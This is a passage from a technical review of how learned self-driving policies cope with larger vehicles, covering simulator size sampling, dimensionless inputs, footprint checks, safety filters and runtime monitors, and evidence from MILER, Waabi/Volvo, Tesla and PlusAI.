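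Near-perfect results on new scenes of a familiar kind thus did not predict complete failure on an unfamiliar kind. The quick repair is encouraging and consistent with the large improvement Oh and Park got from fine-tuning on a truck. But a goal behind the vehicle requires a manoeuvre that may be rare in training, whereas a slightly wider vehicle usually requires the same manoeuvre with less room. The result is therefore more relevant to sizes at which the correct manoeuvre changes, as on the street where a 2.5-metre car should keep going but a 2.6-metre vehicle should wait.

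Engineers may also need to vary the task along with the vehicle size. Gigaflow draws goals from the whole map, so some lie behind the vehicle, which gives the policy a reason to learn three-point turns for long vehicles. TerraTransfer and SHRED pick goals further along the road and reject those that point in a very different direction, so adding longer trucks to either system would give the policy little practice at turning them around.

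### What a wider range costs

A network that has to drive more kinds of vehicle might need more parameters, but the evidence so far suggests that the increase is small. Gigaflow's policy handles its whole range with three million parameters, and SHRED has 6.7 million. In preliminary experiments for the Tartu study, larger networks were hardly more capable than the final ones, which have about 600,000 parameters. To measure the effect of a wider range, engineers could train two policies with the same network and amount of training, one on widths up to 2.5 metres and one on widths up to 3. Testing both at 2.6 metres would show how much the wider range helps, and testing both on ordinary cars would reveal any loss in performance. No such comparison is reported for any of the four systems.

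Longer vehicles also slow the simulator down. Gigaflow finds which road edges a vehicle might touch by dividing the map into squares whose sides are twice the maximum vehicle length. Raising the maximum from 7 to 12 metres would roughly triple both the area of each square and the number of points each check has to consider.

#### Too few large vehicles

Random sampling can produce fewer large vehicles than engineers intend. Under Gigaflow's size distribution, 5.5% of road users should be both longer than 5.5 metres and wider than 2.5 metres. But the simulator draws a size, a position and a heading together, and discards the result if the body doesn't fit on the road. On a straight road 7 metres wide, with every heading equally likely, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide would fit in 43% of draws, and a vehicle 7 metres long and 3 metres wide in only 12%. Gigaflow corrects for a similar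 bias towards wide roads, but its paper describes no correction for size. Drawing the size first, and then trying new positions until the vehicle fits, would avoid the problem.

This may do little harm at Gigaflow's scale. If all sizes drive equally far, 5.5% of 1.6 billion kilometres is 88 million kilometres, and even a quarter of that is a lot of practice. Smaller projects have less driving to divide among vehicle sizes. The better Tartu policy trained on 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

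#### Over-cautious driving when the size is hidden

If the policy doesn't receive the vehicle's size as an input, training it on a wider range of sizes can make it worse at driving ordinary cars. Suppose a gap is safe for vehicles up to 2.5 metres wide. Getting through earns a reward of 1, a collision brings a penalty of 3, and stopping earns nothing. The reward and penalty are close to Gigaflow's reward for reaching a goal and its highest collision penalty.

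| Widths in training | Share that fits | Average reward for driving through |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2.5 m | 100% | 1 |
| 1.5–3 m | 67% | −0.33 |

On the wider range of sizes, a policy that isn't given the vehicle's width earns the highest average reward by stopping every vehicle, even a small car with half a metre to spare on each side. If the collision penalty were only 1, driving through would have a positive average reward, and the policy would send every vehicle into the gap, including those too wide to fit. A policy that is given the width can drive through when the vehicle fits and stop when it doesn't, provided the network learns to use that input.

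The same conflict arises with any property that stays hidden from the policy. The Tartu policies cannot determine tyre grip in advance, so they must corner at a speed that suits a range of conditions.

#### Unrealistic vehicles

Drawing length and width separately creates bodies that no manufacturer builds. Before the simulator discards any, about 18% of Gigaflow's road users are exactly square because their drawn width exceeded their length. Some training on these odd shapes is wasted, but varying length and width independently also keeps a network from using width as a stand-in for length.

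Fixed relationships between properties, such as length and wheelbase in Gigaflow and SHRED, can do more harm. For larger vehicles, engineers should sample the wheelbase and overhangs separately, within limits taken from real vehicles, and give these values to the policy as inputs.

Acceleration needs similar care. SHRED draws acceleration limits for cars and trucks from the same range, so every truck can accelerate at 1.25 metres per second squared or more. At that rate, a 12.2-metre truck starting from a standstill takes 5.5 seconds to clear a 7-metre-wide road. At the 0.7 metres per second squared assumed earlier for a lorry, it would take 7.4 seconds. A policy trained on trucks of the right length could therefore still pull out into gaps that are too short for a real truck.

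### Sampling the edge and extending the range

Sampling vehicle sizes evenly gives a policy the least practice near the limits of the range. If training samples widths evenly from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, 10% of drives use a vehicle within 5 centimetres of 2 metres, but only 5% use one within 5 centimetres of 2.5 metres, because no training vehicle is wider than that. The shortage is worse for vehicles that are extreme in several ways. A vehicle at the upper limit of both width and length has a quarter as many similarly sized vehicles in training as one in the middle of both ranges.

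Engineers can compensate by sampling widths near the upper limit more often. Suppose they draw half of all widths from the full range and the other half from 2.3 to 2.5 metres. The share of drives within 5 centimetres of the upper limit rises from 5% to 15%, while the share within 5 centimetres of 2 metres falls from 10% to 5%. A simpler option is to set the limit well above the width of the largest vehicle the policy will drive. For a 2.6-metre vehicle, training up to 3 metres lets the policy practise with both narrower and wider vehicles.

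A curriculum reaches the same range in stages. OpenAI used one called automatic domain randomisation in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), where the ranges of simulated properties grew as the policy improved. For vehicle width, it could work like this:

1. Train on widths from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, with some drives at exactly 2.5.
2. If the policy fails in fewer than 3% of the drives at the limit, raise the limit by 5 centimetres.
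3. If it fails in more than 10%, lower the limit again.
4. Continue until the limit reaches 3 metres, and keep including narrower vehicles so that the policy doesn't forget how to drive them.

With a curriculum, the policy can already drive a vehicle of almost the same width before it starts on each new one. An untrained policy in a 3-metre-wide vehicle would crash so often that it would learn little about tight gaps. But a fixed threshold can halt the curriculum at a width where even a specialist fails in 12% of drives, however well the policy generalises. Engineers could instead compare the policy with a specialist, or count only routes that a geometric planner has found possible.

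There is no direct evidence for applying either method to vehicle size. Gigaflow, TerraTransfer and SHRED all draw sizes from fixed ranges throughout training. The closest evidence comes from methods that concentrate on informative moments rather than particular sizes. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues turned off the filter that discards uninformative driving steps, the policy levelled off at a much lower score on one CARLA benchmark and ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals. SHRED replaces the filter with a softer rule that replays stretches of driving more often when the outcome differed more from the network's prediction. The filter and the replay rule may both already give large vehicles extra practice in tight places, but neither can provide experience of a vehicle that the simulator never generates.

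## Controllers that use known vehicle geometry, and checks that catch failures

Training on more vehicles teaches a policy the effects of size by example, but engineers already have formulas for many of those effects. They can build the formulas into the policy's inputs or leave the geometry to a conventional planner. They can also check each plan against the vehicle's true dimensions before the vehicle follows it.

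### Dimensionless inputs

The small network that predicted off-tracking failed on the bus because a 6-metre wheelbase was far outside its training range. Dividing the off-tracking formula by the wheelbase L gives

off-tracking / L = R / L − √((R / L)² − 1)

where R is still the radius of the front axle's circle. Only the ratio R / L matters now, and for the bus in the 12-metre turn it is 2. A car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase has the same ratio when its front axle follows a circle of 5.8-metre radius. It off-tracks by 0.78 metres there, and multiplying by 6 / 2.9 gives 1.61 metres, the correct answer for the bus. A network that learned this relation from cars in tight turns could therefore handle the bus without extrapolating. The original training data would not be enough, because the cars all drove the 12-metre turn and their ratios ran only from 3.5 to 5.

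Under the Buckingham π theorem, published in 1914, engineers can normally rewrite a physical relation between n quantities as a relation between n − d dimensionless ratios, where d is the number of independent dimensions, such as length, time and mass, in the quantities' units. Off-tracking, radius and wheelbase are all lengths, so n is 3, d is 1, and two ratios remain.

*Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (Girard, 2023) applies the theorem to control. A policy u = π(x, c), which computes a command u from the state x and the context c, becomes

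u* = π*(x*, c*)

where the stars mark dimensionless versions. Two vehicles are dimensionally similar if they have the same c*. Girard proves that an optimal policy for one is then also optimal for the other, once engineers rescale its inputs and outputs. The proof covers any kind of policy, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. For a vehicle k times as large in every dimension, engineers would divide the distances it observes by k and the speeds by √k, and leave the steering angle as it is.

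Girard tested this on simulated cars with wheelbases of 1, 2 and 3 metres, which had to reach a target in a straight line on a slippery surface. The position of the centre of mass and a length setting in the cost function scaled in proportion to the wheelbase. In dimensionless form, the three optimal controllers were the same apart from small numerical errors. The theorem no longer applies if the ratios differ between two vehicles, although some ratios stop mattering in extreme conditions. On a very broad road, for example, the ratio of vehicle width to road width hardly affects the correct steering.

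*Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard, 2025) examines what happens when the ratios differ. The researchers rescaled existing policies for a simulated pendulum, a real pendulum and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. On dimensionally similar systems, the policies did as well as on the original. On others they did worse, but still better than without rescaling. The runner's scaling used only its mass, leg length and gravity, so a longer body did not change what the policy received. Similarly, widening a car's body would not change what its policy received if engineers scaled everything by wheelbase and left width out of the inputs.

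Engineers can also train the policy in dimensionless form from the start. *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith, 2025) describes a system that converts each state into ratios, lets the policy choose a dimensionless action, and converts that action back into a force. Policies trained on a single pendulum or a single pole on a cart then worked over a wider range of lengths and masses. Charvet and colleagues say the method's main weakness is that it requires measuring the context, such as these lengths and masses. On a road vehicle, the dimensions are easy to measure, but the weight and position of a load are harder.

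### Two narrow gaps

Pascoa and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Oppenheimer and colleagues that a new system's dimensionless inputs must lie inside the range the network was trained on. For example, if engineers train a policy on vehicles up to 2.5 metres wide in passages no narrower than 3 metres, the largest ratio of vehicle width to passage width in training is 2.5 / 3.0 = 0.83.

A 2.6-metre-wide vehicle in a 3.2-metre gap has a ratio of vehicle width to available width of 0.81, which is within the training range even though the vehicle's width is not. In a 3-metre lane the ratio is 0.87, which is outside that range, so the policy has to extrapolate.

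The other ratios must also be within the training range. If every training car had a 2.9-metre wheelbase and widths ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, the ratio of wheelbase to width ranged from 1.16 to 1.93. A 2.6-metre-wide vehicle with the same wheelbase has a ratio of 1.12, so scaling by width brings one input into range but pushes another out. Varying the wheelbase in training would fix this.

Matching every ratio is difficult in practice. Pascoa and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makarun and colleagues tuned a conventional controller on a small remote-controlled car and transferred it to a simulated full-size one. The transfer mostly worked, but the controller needed more tuning, probably because some properties of the small car did not match.

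Much of the world around a vehicle doesn't grow with it. The bus's wheelbase is 2.07 times that of a 2.9-metre car, so a policy that scales by wheelbase receives everything around the bus at about half size:

| Quantity | Real value | Value the car policy receives |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the bus | 2.55 m | 1.23 m |
| Width of a lane | 3.5 m | 1.69 m |
| Width of a pedestrian | 0.5 m | 0.24 m |
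| Walking speed | 1.4 m/s | 0.97 m/s |
| Steering lag | 0.4 s | 0.28 s |

A car policy has probably never trained on a body 1.23 metres wide or on pedestrians as thin as scaling makes them. Scaling also shrinks lane markings. It leaves the friction coefficient unchanged, because the coefficient has no units, but truck tyres grip less than car tyres. For two vehicles to be similar, reaction time would have to grow with the square root of size, so a car with a lag of 0.2 seconds matches a bus with a lag of 0.29 seconds, not 0.4. Rescaling the training maps, as Gigaflow does, can supply narrower lanes but not smaller pedestrians.

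Dimensionless inputs are therefore more useful for the mechanics of turning than for driving in traffic.

### Clearance instead of distance from the centre

For narrow gaps, engineers can use a simpler input than a ratio. Suppose a sensor at the centre of the vehicle measures the distance r to the nearest obstacle in a direction φ, measured from straight ahead. In that direction, the edge of a rectangular body of length l and width w is at a distance

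b = the smaller of l / (2 · |cos φ|) and w / (2 · |sin φ|)

from the sensor. The policy can receive r − b, the free space beyond the bodywork, instead of r.

A 2.6-metre vehicle in the middle of a 3.1-metre gap has 25 centimetres between its bodywork and each wall, the same as a 2.5-metre vehicle in a 3-metre gap. A policy that uses this clearance and trained on the second case can apply what it learned there to the first. Measured from the vehicle's centre, the distances to each wall are 1.55 and 1.50 metres, so the wider vehicle appears to have more room. With width ratios, the policy would have to extrapolate, because the ratio is 0.84 in the first case and 0.83 in the second. In the 3-metre lane, it would have to extrapolate even with clearance, because the 2.6-metre vehicle has 20 centimetres on each side, less than any vehicle had in training.

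Clearance accounts for a vehicle's width only at the present moment. A policy still needs the wheelbase and overhangs to predict where the body will go next. It also needs the length, because the same heading error reduces clearance more in a longer vehicle.

Researchers have tried similar ideas on mobile robots. *Map-less Navigation* (2020) presents a method for transferring one trained agent's skill to robots of different sizes and speed limits without retraining. These robots don't have to keep to lanes or swing wide for a trailer.

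### Learned proposals and a geometric planner

A more thorough option is to keep vehicle size out of the learned part. A network predicts where the road and other road users will be, or proposes paths, and a planner then finds a path that suits the actual vehicle. Many such planners use model predictive control (MPC). Several times a second, the controller simulates the vehicle's response to possible commands over the next few seconds, picks the best sequence, carries out its first command and starts again. Adapting the planner to a bus then means changing a few numbers in the vehicle model.

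The waypoint system of Müller and colleagues was an early step towards this approach, but used a simple PID controller instead of a planner. Their one-fifth-scale truck completed all 11 of its road-following trials, while the best network that worked directly from camera images completed 27%. On three longer routes totalling 2.8 kilometres, the truck had ten mild infractions, a category that includes scraping the kerb, and once got stuck with two wheels on the kerb. The controller had no information about kerbs or the truck's footprint, so it couldn't correct a waypoint that led over a kerb.

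Liu and colleagues reweighted the paths proposed for their fire truck to favor those the truck could follow. Each path's weight was proportional to exp(V), where V is a network's estimate of the total reward the truck's controller would earn on that path. A path whose V is higher by 2 is therefore about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen. Unlike a geometric planner, this method needs a controller trained on each new vehicle. V also measures only whether the truck can follow the path, so it doesn't account for the truck's body hitting something on the way.

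Choosing among proposals also fails when none of them suits the truck. A model trained on cars may rarely propose swinging wide before a turn. If 1% of its proposals suit the truck, 100 independent proposals will include no suitable path 37% of the time. A planner that searches for its own path avoids this problem, but it still relies on the network's predictions of traffic. Those could be wrong around a truck, since an oncoming driver might give way to a truck but not to a car.

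### AnyCar and learned vehicle models

A planner can also use a learned vehicle model. *AnyCar to Anywhere* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer network that predicts how a car will move. The network adapts to the car using its recent states and commands, much as SPARC does. The researchers trained it in four simulators on cars of many sizes, then fine-tuned it on 10 minutes of real driving. An MPC controller steers the car by testing 600 random command sequences on the model and combining those that follow the desired path best. It does this 50 times a second on a desktop graphics card.

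The table shows how well the small test cars followed a racing line. The error combines distance from the line with error in speed. Only the first setting was in the fine-tuning data.

| Test car | AnyCar | AnyCar without real data | Fitted bicycle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 scale, towing a box | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 1/10 scale, four plastic wheels | 0.335 | 0.45 | 0.334 |
| 1/10 scale, plastic wheels and a box | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
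| 1/16 scale, plastic wheels | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The fitted bicycle model, which Xiao and colleagues call a specialist, is a simple model with its parameters adjusted to the car, so it sets a lower standard than a specialist policy would. In the first row, it predicted the car's motion better than AnyCar, with an error of 0.14 against 0.27, but the car followed the line less closely with it than with AnyCar. When the 1/16-scale car drove at 2 metres per second with less accurate position estimates, AnyCar's error was less than half the bicycle model's.

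These results support using learned models when tyres or loads change, but they are weaker evidence about larger vehicles. The only change of size was from a 1/10-scale car to a smaller one, and the simulated training may already have included that size. The model also predicts only the car's position, heading and speeds, so another component has to choose a path with room for the body. Xiao and colleagues leave it to future work to make the controller account for safety and the model's uncertainty.

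### Checking the footprint of each path

Even if a policy plans badly for a large vehicle, a separate program can reject its worst paths. The following check needs the vehicle's dimensions, a map of nearby obstacles and a planned path for the rear axle:

1. Reject the path if its radius is ever smaller than L / tan(δ), where δ is the vehicle's largest steering angle.
2. Divide the path into steps so short that no point on the body moves more than 10 centimetres in one step.
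3. After each step, place a rectangle with the vehicle's true length, width and overhangs at the planned position and heading.
4. Enlarge the rectangle on every side by a safety margin, plus 5 centimetres for obstacles that the body could touch between steps.
5. Reject the path if the rectangle overlaps an obstacle or the predicted position of another road user, or if a wheel crosses a kerb.
6. If the path fails, check the next proposal. If every proposal fails, brake along the last path that passed.

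The width has to include the mirrors. The 5-centimetre margin is enough for stationary obstacles, but moving ones need more. The check would then catch a bus about to put its rear wheels over the kerb by following a car's path, or about to swing its tail into someone at a stop.

It assumes that the vehicle will follow the path closely, and the safety margin has to cover any error. The next table assumes a 2.6-metre vehicle and the earlier steering error, which has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. For simplicity, it leaves out the extra 5 centimetres.

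| Safety margin | Narrowest gap accepted | Probability of contact in that gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2.8 m | 32% |
| 20 cm | 3.0 m | 5% |
| 30 cm | 3.2 m | 0.3% |

A margin of 30 centimetres makes contact rare but keeps the vehicle out of every 3-metre gap. If the only way forward is through one, the vehicle stops safely but can't complete its route.

The check is also limited by the length of the plan. On the street where a 2.6-metre-wide vehicle should wait for an oncoming car before passing a 30-metre row of parked cars, a four-second plan at 5 metres per second covers only 20 metres. The check could therefore let the vehicle start passing the row and detect the conflict only once it was beside the parked cars. Braking would then prevent a collision but block the street. To avoid this, the check would have to confirm that each plan ends somewhere the vehicle can reasonably stop.

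### Filters that keep a way out

Reachability analysis considers all the paths a vehicle could take, not just the planned one, to compute the states from which it cannot avoid a collision. A filter then overrides the policy before the vehicle enters one of those states. The result depends on what engineers assume about other drivers. If they assume that any oncoming car might swerve at any moment, almost every position on a two-way street counts as unsafe.

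A barrier function does a similar job with one formula. For a vehicle approaching a place where it must be able to stop, engineers could use

h = d − v · t − v² / 2b

where d is the distance to that place, v the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the deceleration. As long as h is positive, the vehicle can still stop in time. The filter might let h shrink by at most 10% per step, so that it never reaches zero. When the policy's command would break this rule, the filter replaces it with the closest command that doesn't.

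The filter's delay and deceleration values have to match the vehicle. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared needs 17 metres to stop. A lorry with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared needs 26 metres. A filter with the car's values would let the lorry get more than 9 metres too close. Steering and braking limits can also leave no command that satisfies every rule at once, for example when one barrier function requires braking and another requires keeping clear of a vehicle behind.

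Accurate vehicle models also take time to compute. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned policy with an MPC planner that used a simplified bicycle model, on a 1/10-scale car at an intersection. The planner took 13.2 milliseconds to choose a command, and the policy took 0.2 milliseconds. The policy avoided 6 of 10 head-on collisions, while the planner avoided 1 of 10. When the other car came from the side, the policy avoided one more collision in ten trials than the planner did.

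Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the head-on result to the planner's computing time. But the tests ran at 1 metre per second, and a car at that speed moves only 1.3 centimetres in 13 milliseconds. The simplified model or the planner's short horizon may therefore matter more. Either way, a planner with the correct footprint can still fail in an emergency.

### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

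The simplest monitor checks whether the vehicle's dimensions fall within the training range. It takes one line of code and would flag the 2.6-metre-wide vehicle before it left the depot. But the warning would stay on for the whole drive, including long stretches of highway where 10 centimetres of extra width make no difference.

Monitors that look for unusual sensor inputs have a similar weakness. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a network that balances a pole on a cart. When the researchers changed gravity or the pole's length or mass, the cart's motion often differed greatly from its motion in training, yet the pole stayed up. The reverse can happen with vehicle size, because a policy that isn't given the vehicle's width may receive ordinary inputs just before the vehicle scrapes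 a wall.

Lin and colleagues therefore built a monitor that predicts danger directly. From a car's last five states, a network predicts the next five and the smallest margin by which the car will keep its required distance from obstacles. The monitor raises an alarm if that margin is smaller than C, an allowance for prediction error. C is the (1 − δₜ) quantile of past errors, and δₜ changes at every step:

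δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 · (0.1 − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. Each such error lowers δₜ and so makes the monitor more cautious. The researchers also retrained the prediction network on stretches of driving where it had made large errors. They tested the monitor on two simulated cars under conditions that the driving policies had not met in training. Recall is the share of real violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

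| Condition | Recall, before and after retraining | Precision, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Five lidar rays missing | 0.56 → 0.94 | 0.92 → 0.76 |
| Noisy lidar | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.61 → 0.79 |
| Five other cars instead of one | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.54 → 0.59 |

After retraining, the monitor warned almost five steps ahead on average, close to its maximum of five. But 21–41% of its alarms were false, and a vehicle that braked hard at each one would endanger traffic behind it. The improved recall with missing lidar rays also depended on data with rays missing, so a monitor for a new bus might first need recordings of that bus in difficulty.

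With these settings, the allowance is mathematically guaranteed to cover the prediction error in at least a fraction 0.9 − 21/T of T steps, however conditions have changed. That minimum is 79.5% over 200 steps but only 6% over 25, and the uncovered steps could be the ones just before a collision. The study also assumes that the monitor has error-free information about the map, the obstacles and the car's position.

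None of these tests changed the vehicle's size, and the monitor has a particular size built into it. It measures distance from a single point on the car, and in one of the two simulations the required distance to other vehicles was 5.4 metres. The front of a 12-metre bus is 6 metres from its centre, so the bus could hit another vehicle before the measured distance fell below 5.4 metres. Measuring from the edge of the vehicle's footprint would correct this, but the network that predicts the vehicle's motion would still have learned from cars.

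## Evidence from real cars and trucks

Most of the physical vehicles in the studies described so far were scale models, such as the one-fifth-scale truck of Müller and colleagues. Evidence from full-sized vehicles comes from one academic test with reported measurements and from companies, which mostly don't report any.

### One policy in two test vehicles

*MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that drove two full-sized vehicles around a 3-kilometre track with trees, containers, hairpin bends and stretches of tall grass. The policy trained only in simulation, using the wheelbase of the smaller vehicle, MuCAR-4.

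| | MuCAR-4 | MuCAR-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelbase | 2.60 m | 2.86 m |
| Mass | 1.8 t | 2.5 t |
| Conditions | Dry, daylight | Rain, evening |
| Laps completed | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Average speed | 4.36 m/s | 4.19 m/s |
| Average distance from the route | 0.96 m | 1.06 m |

The two vehicles covered 17.3 kilometres in total without human intervention. Steinecker and colleagues don't report the width or length of either one.

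MuCAR-3 is only slightly outside the training range, which is a single wheelbase. In the 12-metre-radius turn used earlier, MuCAR-4 off-tracks by 29 centimetres and MuCAR-3 by 35, so a driver who mistook one for the other would misjudge the rear wheels' position by 6 centimetres. The same mistake with the bus would give an error of more than a metre.

The policy also controls the real vehicle only indirectly, by driving a virtual one that the real vehicle's computer simulates during the drive. The virtual vehicle presumably has the 2.60-metre wheelbase from training. Cameras and lidar supply an overhead map of drivable ground. Software shifts this map to the virtual vehicle's position, and the policy drives the virtual vehicle through it. A conventional controller then steers the real vehicle to stay as close as possible to the virtual one.

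In this arrangement, the controller compensates for the difference in wheelbase. A vehicle with MuCAR-4's wheelbase, steered to its limit of 25 degrees, moves its rear axle around a circle with a radius of 5.5 metres. MuCAR-3 needs a steering angle of 27 degrees to follow the same circle, so the controller adds 2 degrees. Steinecker and colleagues set the simulated limits low enough that both real vehicles could match the simulated motion.

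With the virtual vehicle removed and the policy's commands applied directly, MuCAR-3 failed to get around the first curve and stopped in front of an obstacle. The cause could be its longer wheelbase, but it could also be friction and delays, which the simulation leaves out and which affect MuCAR-4 too. Repeating the test on MuCAR-4 would have helped separate these causes, but the paper reports it only for MuCAR-3.

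MuCAR-3's unfinished lap ended at a narrow gap it had driven through on the previous lap. Steinecker and colleagues think rain and fading light made the perception system mark too much of the gap as blocked. The vehicle's size is an unlikely cause, because the wheelbase was the only vehicle-specific number in training, so the policy plans for the same body in both vehicles. A real body wider than the simulated one would create the opposite danger, because the policy would enter gaps with less room to spare than in simulation.

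In a separate test on a paved 1.8-kilometre track without obstacles, the paths of the two vehicles were 12.4 centimetres apart on average. When both received the same overhead view from a stored map, the distance fell to 7.8 centimetres, and the average difference in speed fell from 0.32 to 0.15 metres per second. Differences in perception therefore accounted for over a third of the difference in path and about half of the difference in speed. Wheelbase, mass and the vehicles' own control systems could all have contributed to the rest.

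Near-identical paths are a good result for two vehicles this similar, but a bus would need a different path through a tight turn. Even after a billion training steps, the policy never learned to swing out before a hairpin bend, a manoeuvre that long vehicles need most. *MILER* is good evidence that a conventional controller can compensate for a 10% longer wheelbase and a 39% greater mass, but it provides little evidence on whether a learned policy can extrapolate to a larger body.

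### The Waabi and Volvo transfer

In June 2026, the Canadian self-driving company Waabi (2026) announced that its software, the Waabi Driver, had been trained to drive a Peterbilt 579 and then drove a Volvo VNL Autonomous on highways and city streets. According to Waabi, the Volvo needed no human intervention from the first mile, and the software needed no fine-tuning or new data, real or simulated. If so, this was a zero-shot transfer on public roads to a truck with different sensors and controls.

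Waabi's transfer between two trucks would not be a transfer to a larger class of vehicle, because both are heavy tractors that pull semi-trailers. Waabi mentions "different vehicle sizes and shapes" but gives no dimensions for either truck, and no mileage, routes or failure counts. *Waabi, Volvo Claim Breakthrough in Scaling Autonomous Trucking* (Roberts, 2026) repeats the claim about size without figures.

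The general US width limit of 102 inches applies to both trucks, and the trailer, the longest part of the combination, can stay the same. A different tractor can still affect how the truck takes a tight corner, but most of the off-tracking comes from the trailer.

The Volvo may have been inside the training range. Waabi doesn't say whether all its simulated trucks had the Peterbilt's dimensions and sensor positions. If the simulator varied them, as in domain randomisation, driving the Volvo might have required only interpolation.

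The system may also handle vehicle size outside its learned part. Waabi previously described the software as modular, with intermediate results that engineers can inspect. A planner in such a system could use the Volvo's true footprint. Waabi now calls the system "end-to-end", but a system trained end to end can still include an explicit vehicle model.

In one caption of its announcement, Waabi goes further and says that the transfer required no engineering. This presumably refers only to the driving model, since connecting software to new sensors, steering and brakes is engineering. *Waabi and Volvo team up to advance autonomous trucking* (Awan, 2025) reported that the companies had integrated the Waabi Driver with the Volvo truck by October 2025, eight months before the announcement.

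Volvo Group's venture capital arm became a strategic investor in Waabi in 2023, according to Trucking Dive, so Volvo's endorsement isn't independent confirmation. *Waabi COO says company's autonomous trucks are ready for deployment* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Volvo still had to finish its technical validation before deployment. By mid-October the trucks were hauling freight for a customer, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026).

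Commercial use is a stronger sign of confidence than a demonstration, but it came more than three months after the announcement. Waabi could have retrained the system on Volvo driving in that time, so the freight runs don't show that the original transfer was zero-shot.

### Tesla's Cybertruck, Cybercab and Semi

Tesla offers its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, on vehicles of several sizes. The largest passenger vehicle is the Cybertruck, a pickup with a wheelbase of about 3.6 metres, compared with 2.9 for the Model Y. Its rear wheels also steer, which reduces off-tracking at low speed and makes it handle more like a shorter vehicle. If only its front wheels steered, it would off-track by 55 centimetres in the 12-metre turn, compared with 36 for the Model Y.

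Tesla began delivering the Cybertruck in November 2023 and released Full Self-Driving for it about ten months later. Tesla could have collected driving data from the pickup during that time, though the delay doesn't prove that it trained on any.

Remarks about a newer vehicle make this more likely. On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, chief executive Elon Musk said the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, has a new chassis, so Tesla had to gather driving data specific to it before putting many of them on the road. Tesla did this using Cybercabs fitted with steering wheels and pedals. Musk contrasted the Cybercab with the Model 3, the Model Y and "our other vehicles", which already supply data from millions of cars.

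The Cybercab is a small car, so it provides no direct evidence about larger vehicles. But if a new small car needs its own data, a pickup with a much longer wheelbase probably did too. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, said on the same call that the models that drive the Model Y would also work on the Cybercab. That is consistent with the Cybercab needing its own data, because Tesla may train one network for every vehicle on data from all of them. Or it may use the Cybercab data only to calibrate a controller, since Musk spoke of calibrating to the chassis.

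A self-driving Tesla Semi would be a move to a much larger vehicle, an electric tractor that can weigh 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes) with a loaded trailer. Musk expected to have self-driving working on it "probably around the end of this year or early next year". Transport Topics' *Tesla to turn self-driving focus to trucks in 2027 at latest* interprets this as the date when development will speed up. Musk did say that the Semi would have lower priority than Tesla's cars for about six months. On either reading, his statement is a forecast and provides no evidence of transfer.

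Tesla also seems unlikely to attempt the move without data from the truck. Clean Trucking's *Tesla Semi spotted testing FSD technology on public roads* (2026) reports that someone saw a Semi in California with extra sensors and validation hardware. Developers use such equipment to collect data or to check what a vehicle's own cameras detect. The sighting is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether Tesla used any data from the truck for training. Tesla may also have data from customers' trucks, because PepsiCo has used Semis since December 2022. Revell's *Tesla begins delivering Semi trucks to customers after years of delays* (2026) reports that deliveries from the Nevada factory started in September 2026, so the supply of data should now grow.

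Lockridge (2026) asks in *Tesla Wants a Self-Driving Semi. Are Cameras Enough?* whether Tesla's camera-only approach will suit a truck as heavy as the Semi at highway speeds. Stopping distance is one reason it might not. With the brakes assumed earlier, a car needs 61 metres to stop from 100 kilometres per hour and a lorry needs 91, so a system in the lorry has to detect a stationary obstacle 30 metres further away. Accuracy at that distance matters less when a network is trained on cars, so the Semi could need better perception as well as different steering.

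### Training on trucks from the start

PlusAI, which develops self-driving software for trucks, avoids the problem of applying a policy to a larger vehicle by including heavy trucks in training. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* notes that leading academic self-play systems focused on cars and local streets. The company added highways and Class 8 trucks, the heaviest category on American roads. Its driving system, SuperDrive, also builds on more than 7 million miles of recorded expert driving.

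SuperDrive therefore doesn't test whether a car policy can extrapolate to a truck. PlusAI's choice suggests that its engineers were unwilling to rely on extrapolation. The company doesn't report the range of truck and trailer sizes in its simulator, or whether the policy receives those sizes as inputs.

SuperDrive generates several candidate paths, and a separate safety layer, Guardrails, screens them with collision checks. When a truck with this software stays off a kerb, the learned policy may have planned well, or Guardrails may have rejected a bad plan. PlusAI could distinguish these cases by publishing the share of paths that Guardrails rejects. If that share rose sharply when engineers moved the policy to a longer truck, the policy would be planning worse even if the truck never hit anything.

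### What deployment reports leave out

A company has much more reason to announce a successful transfer than a failed one. If a developer tried its software on five new trucks and described only the best result, it would mislead readers even if every sentence were true.

Mileage can also be misleading. If a truck covers 1,000 miles without an intervention, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3 interventions per 1,000 miles. But if those miles included only 20 tight turns, the truck could still be failing on up to 14% of such turns. The rest of the distance would provide little evidence about how the policy handles the truck's size.

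Companies also decide which events to count. Elluswamy told investors that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with no "notable" incidents. The figure is for cars, and Elluswamy didn't define "notable". For a larger vehicle, a scraped mirror or a rear wheel on the kerb might not seem notable, although those are the first failures to expect if a policy plans as if the vehicle were smaller than it is.

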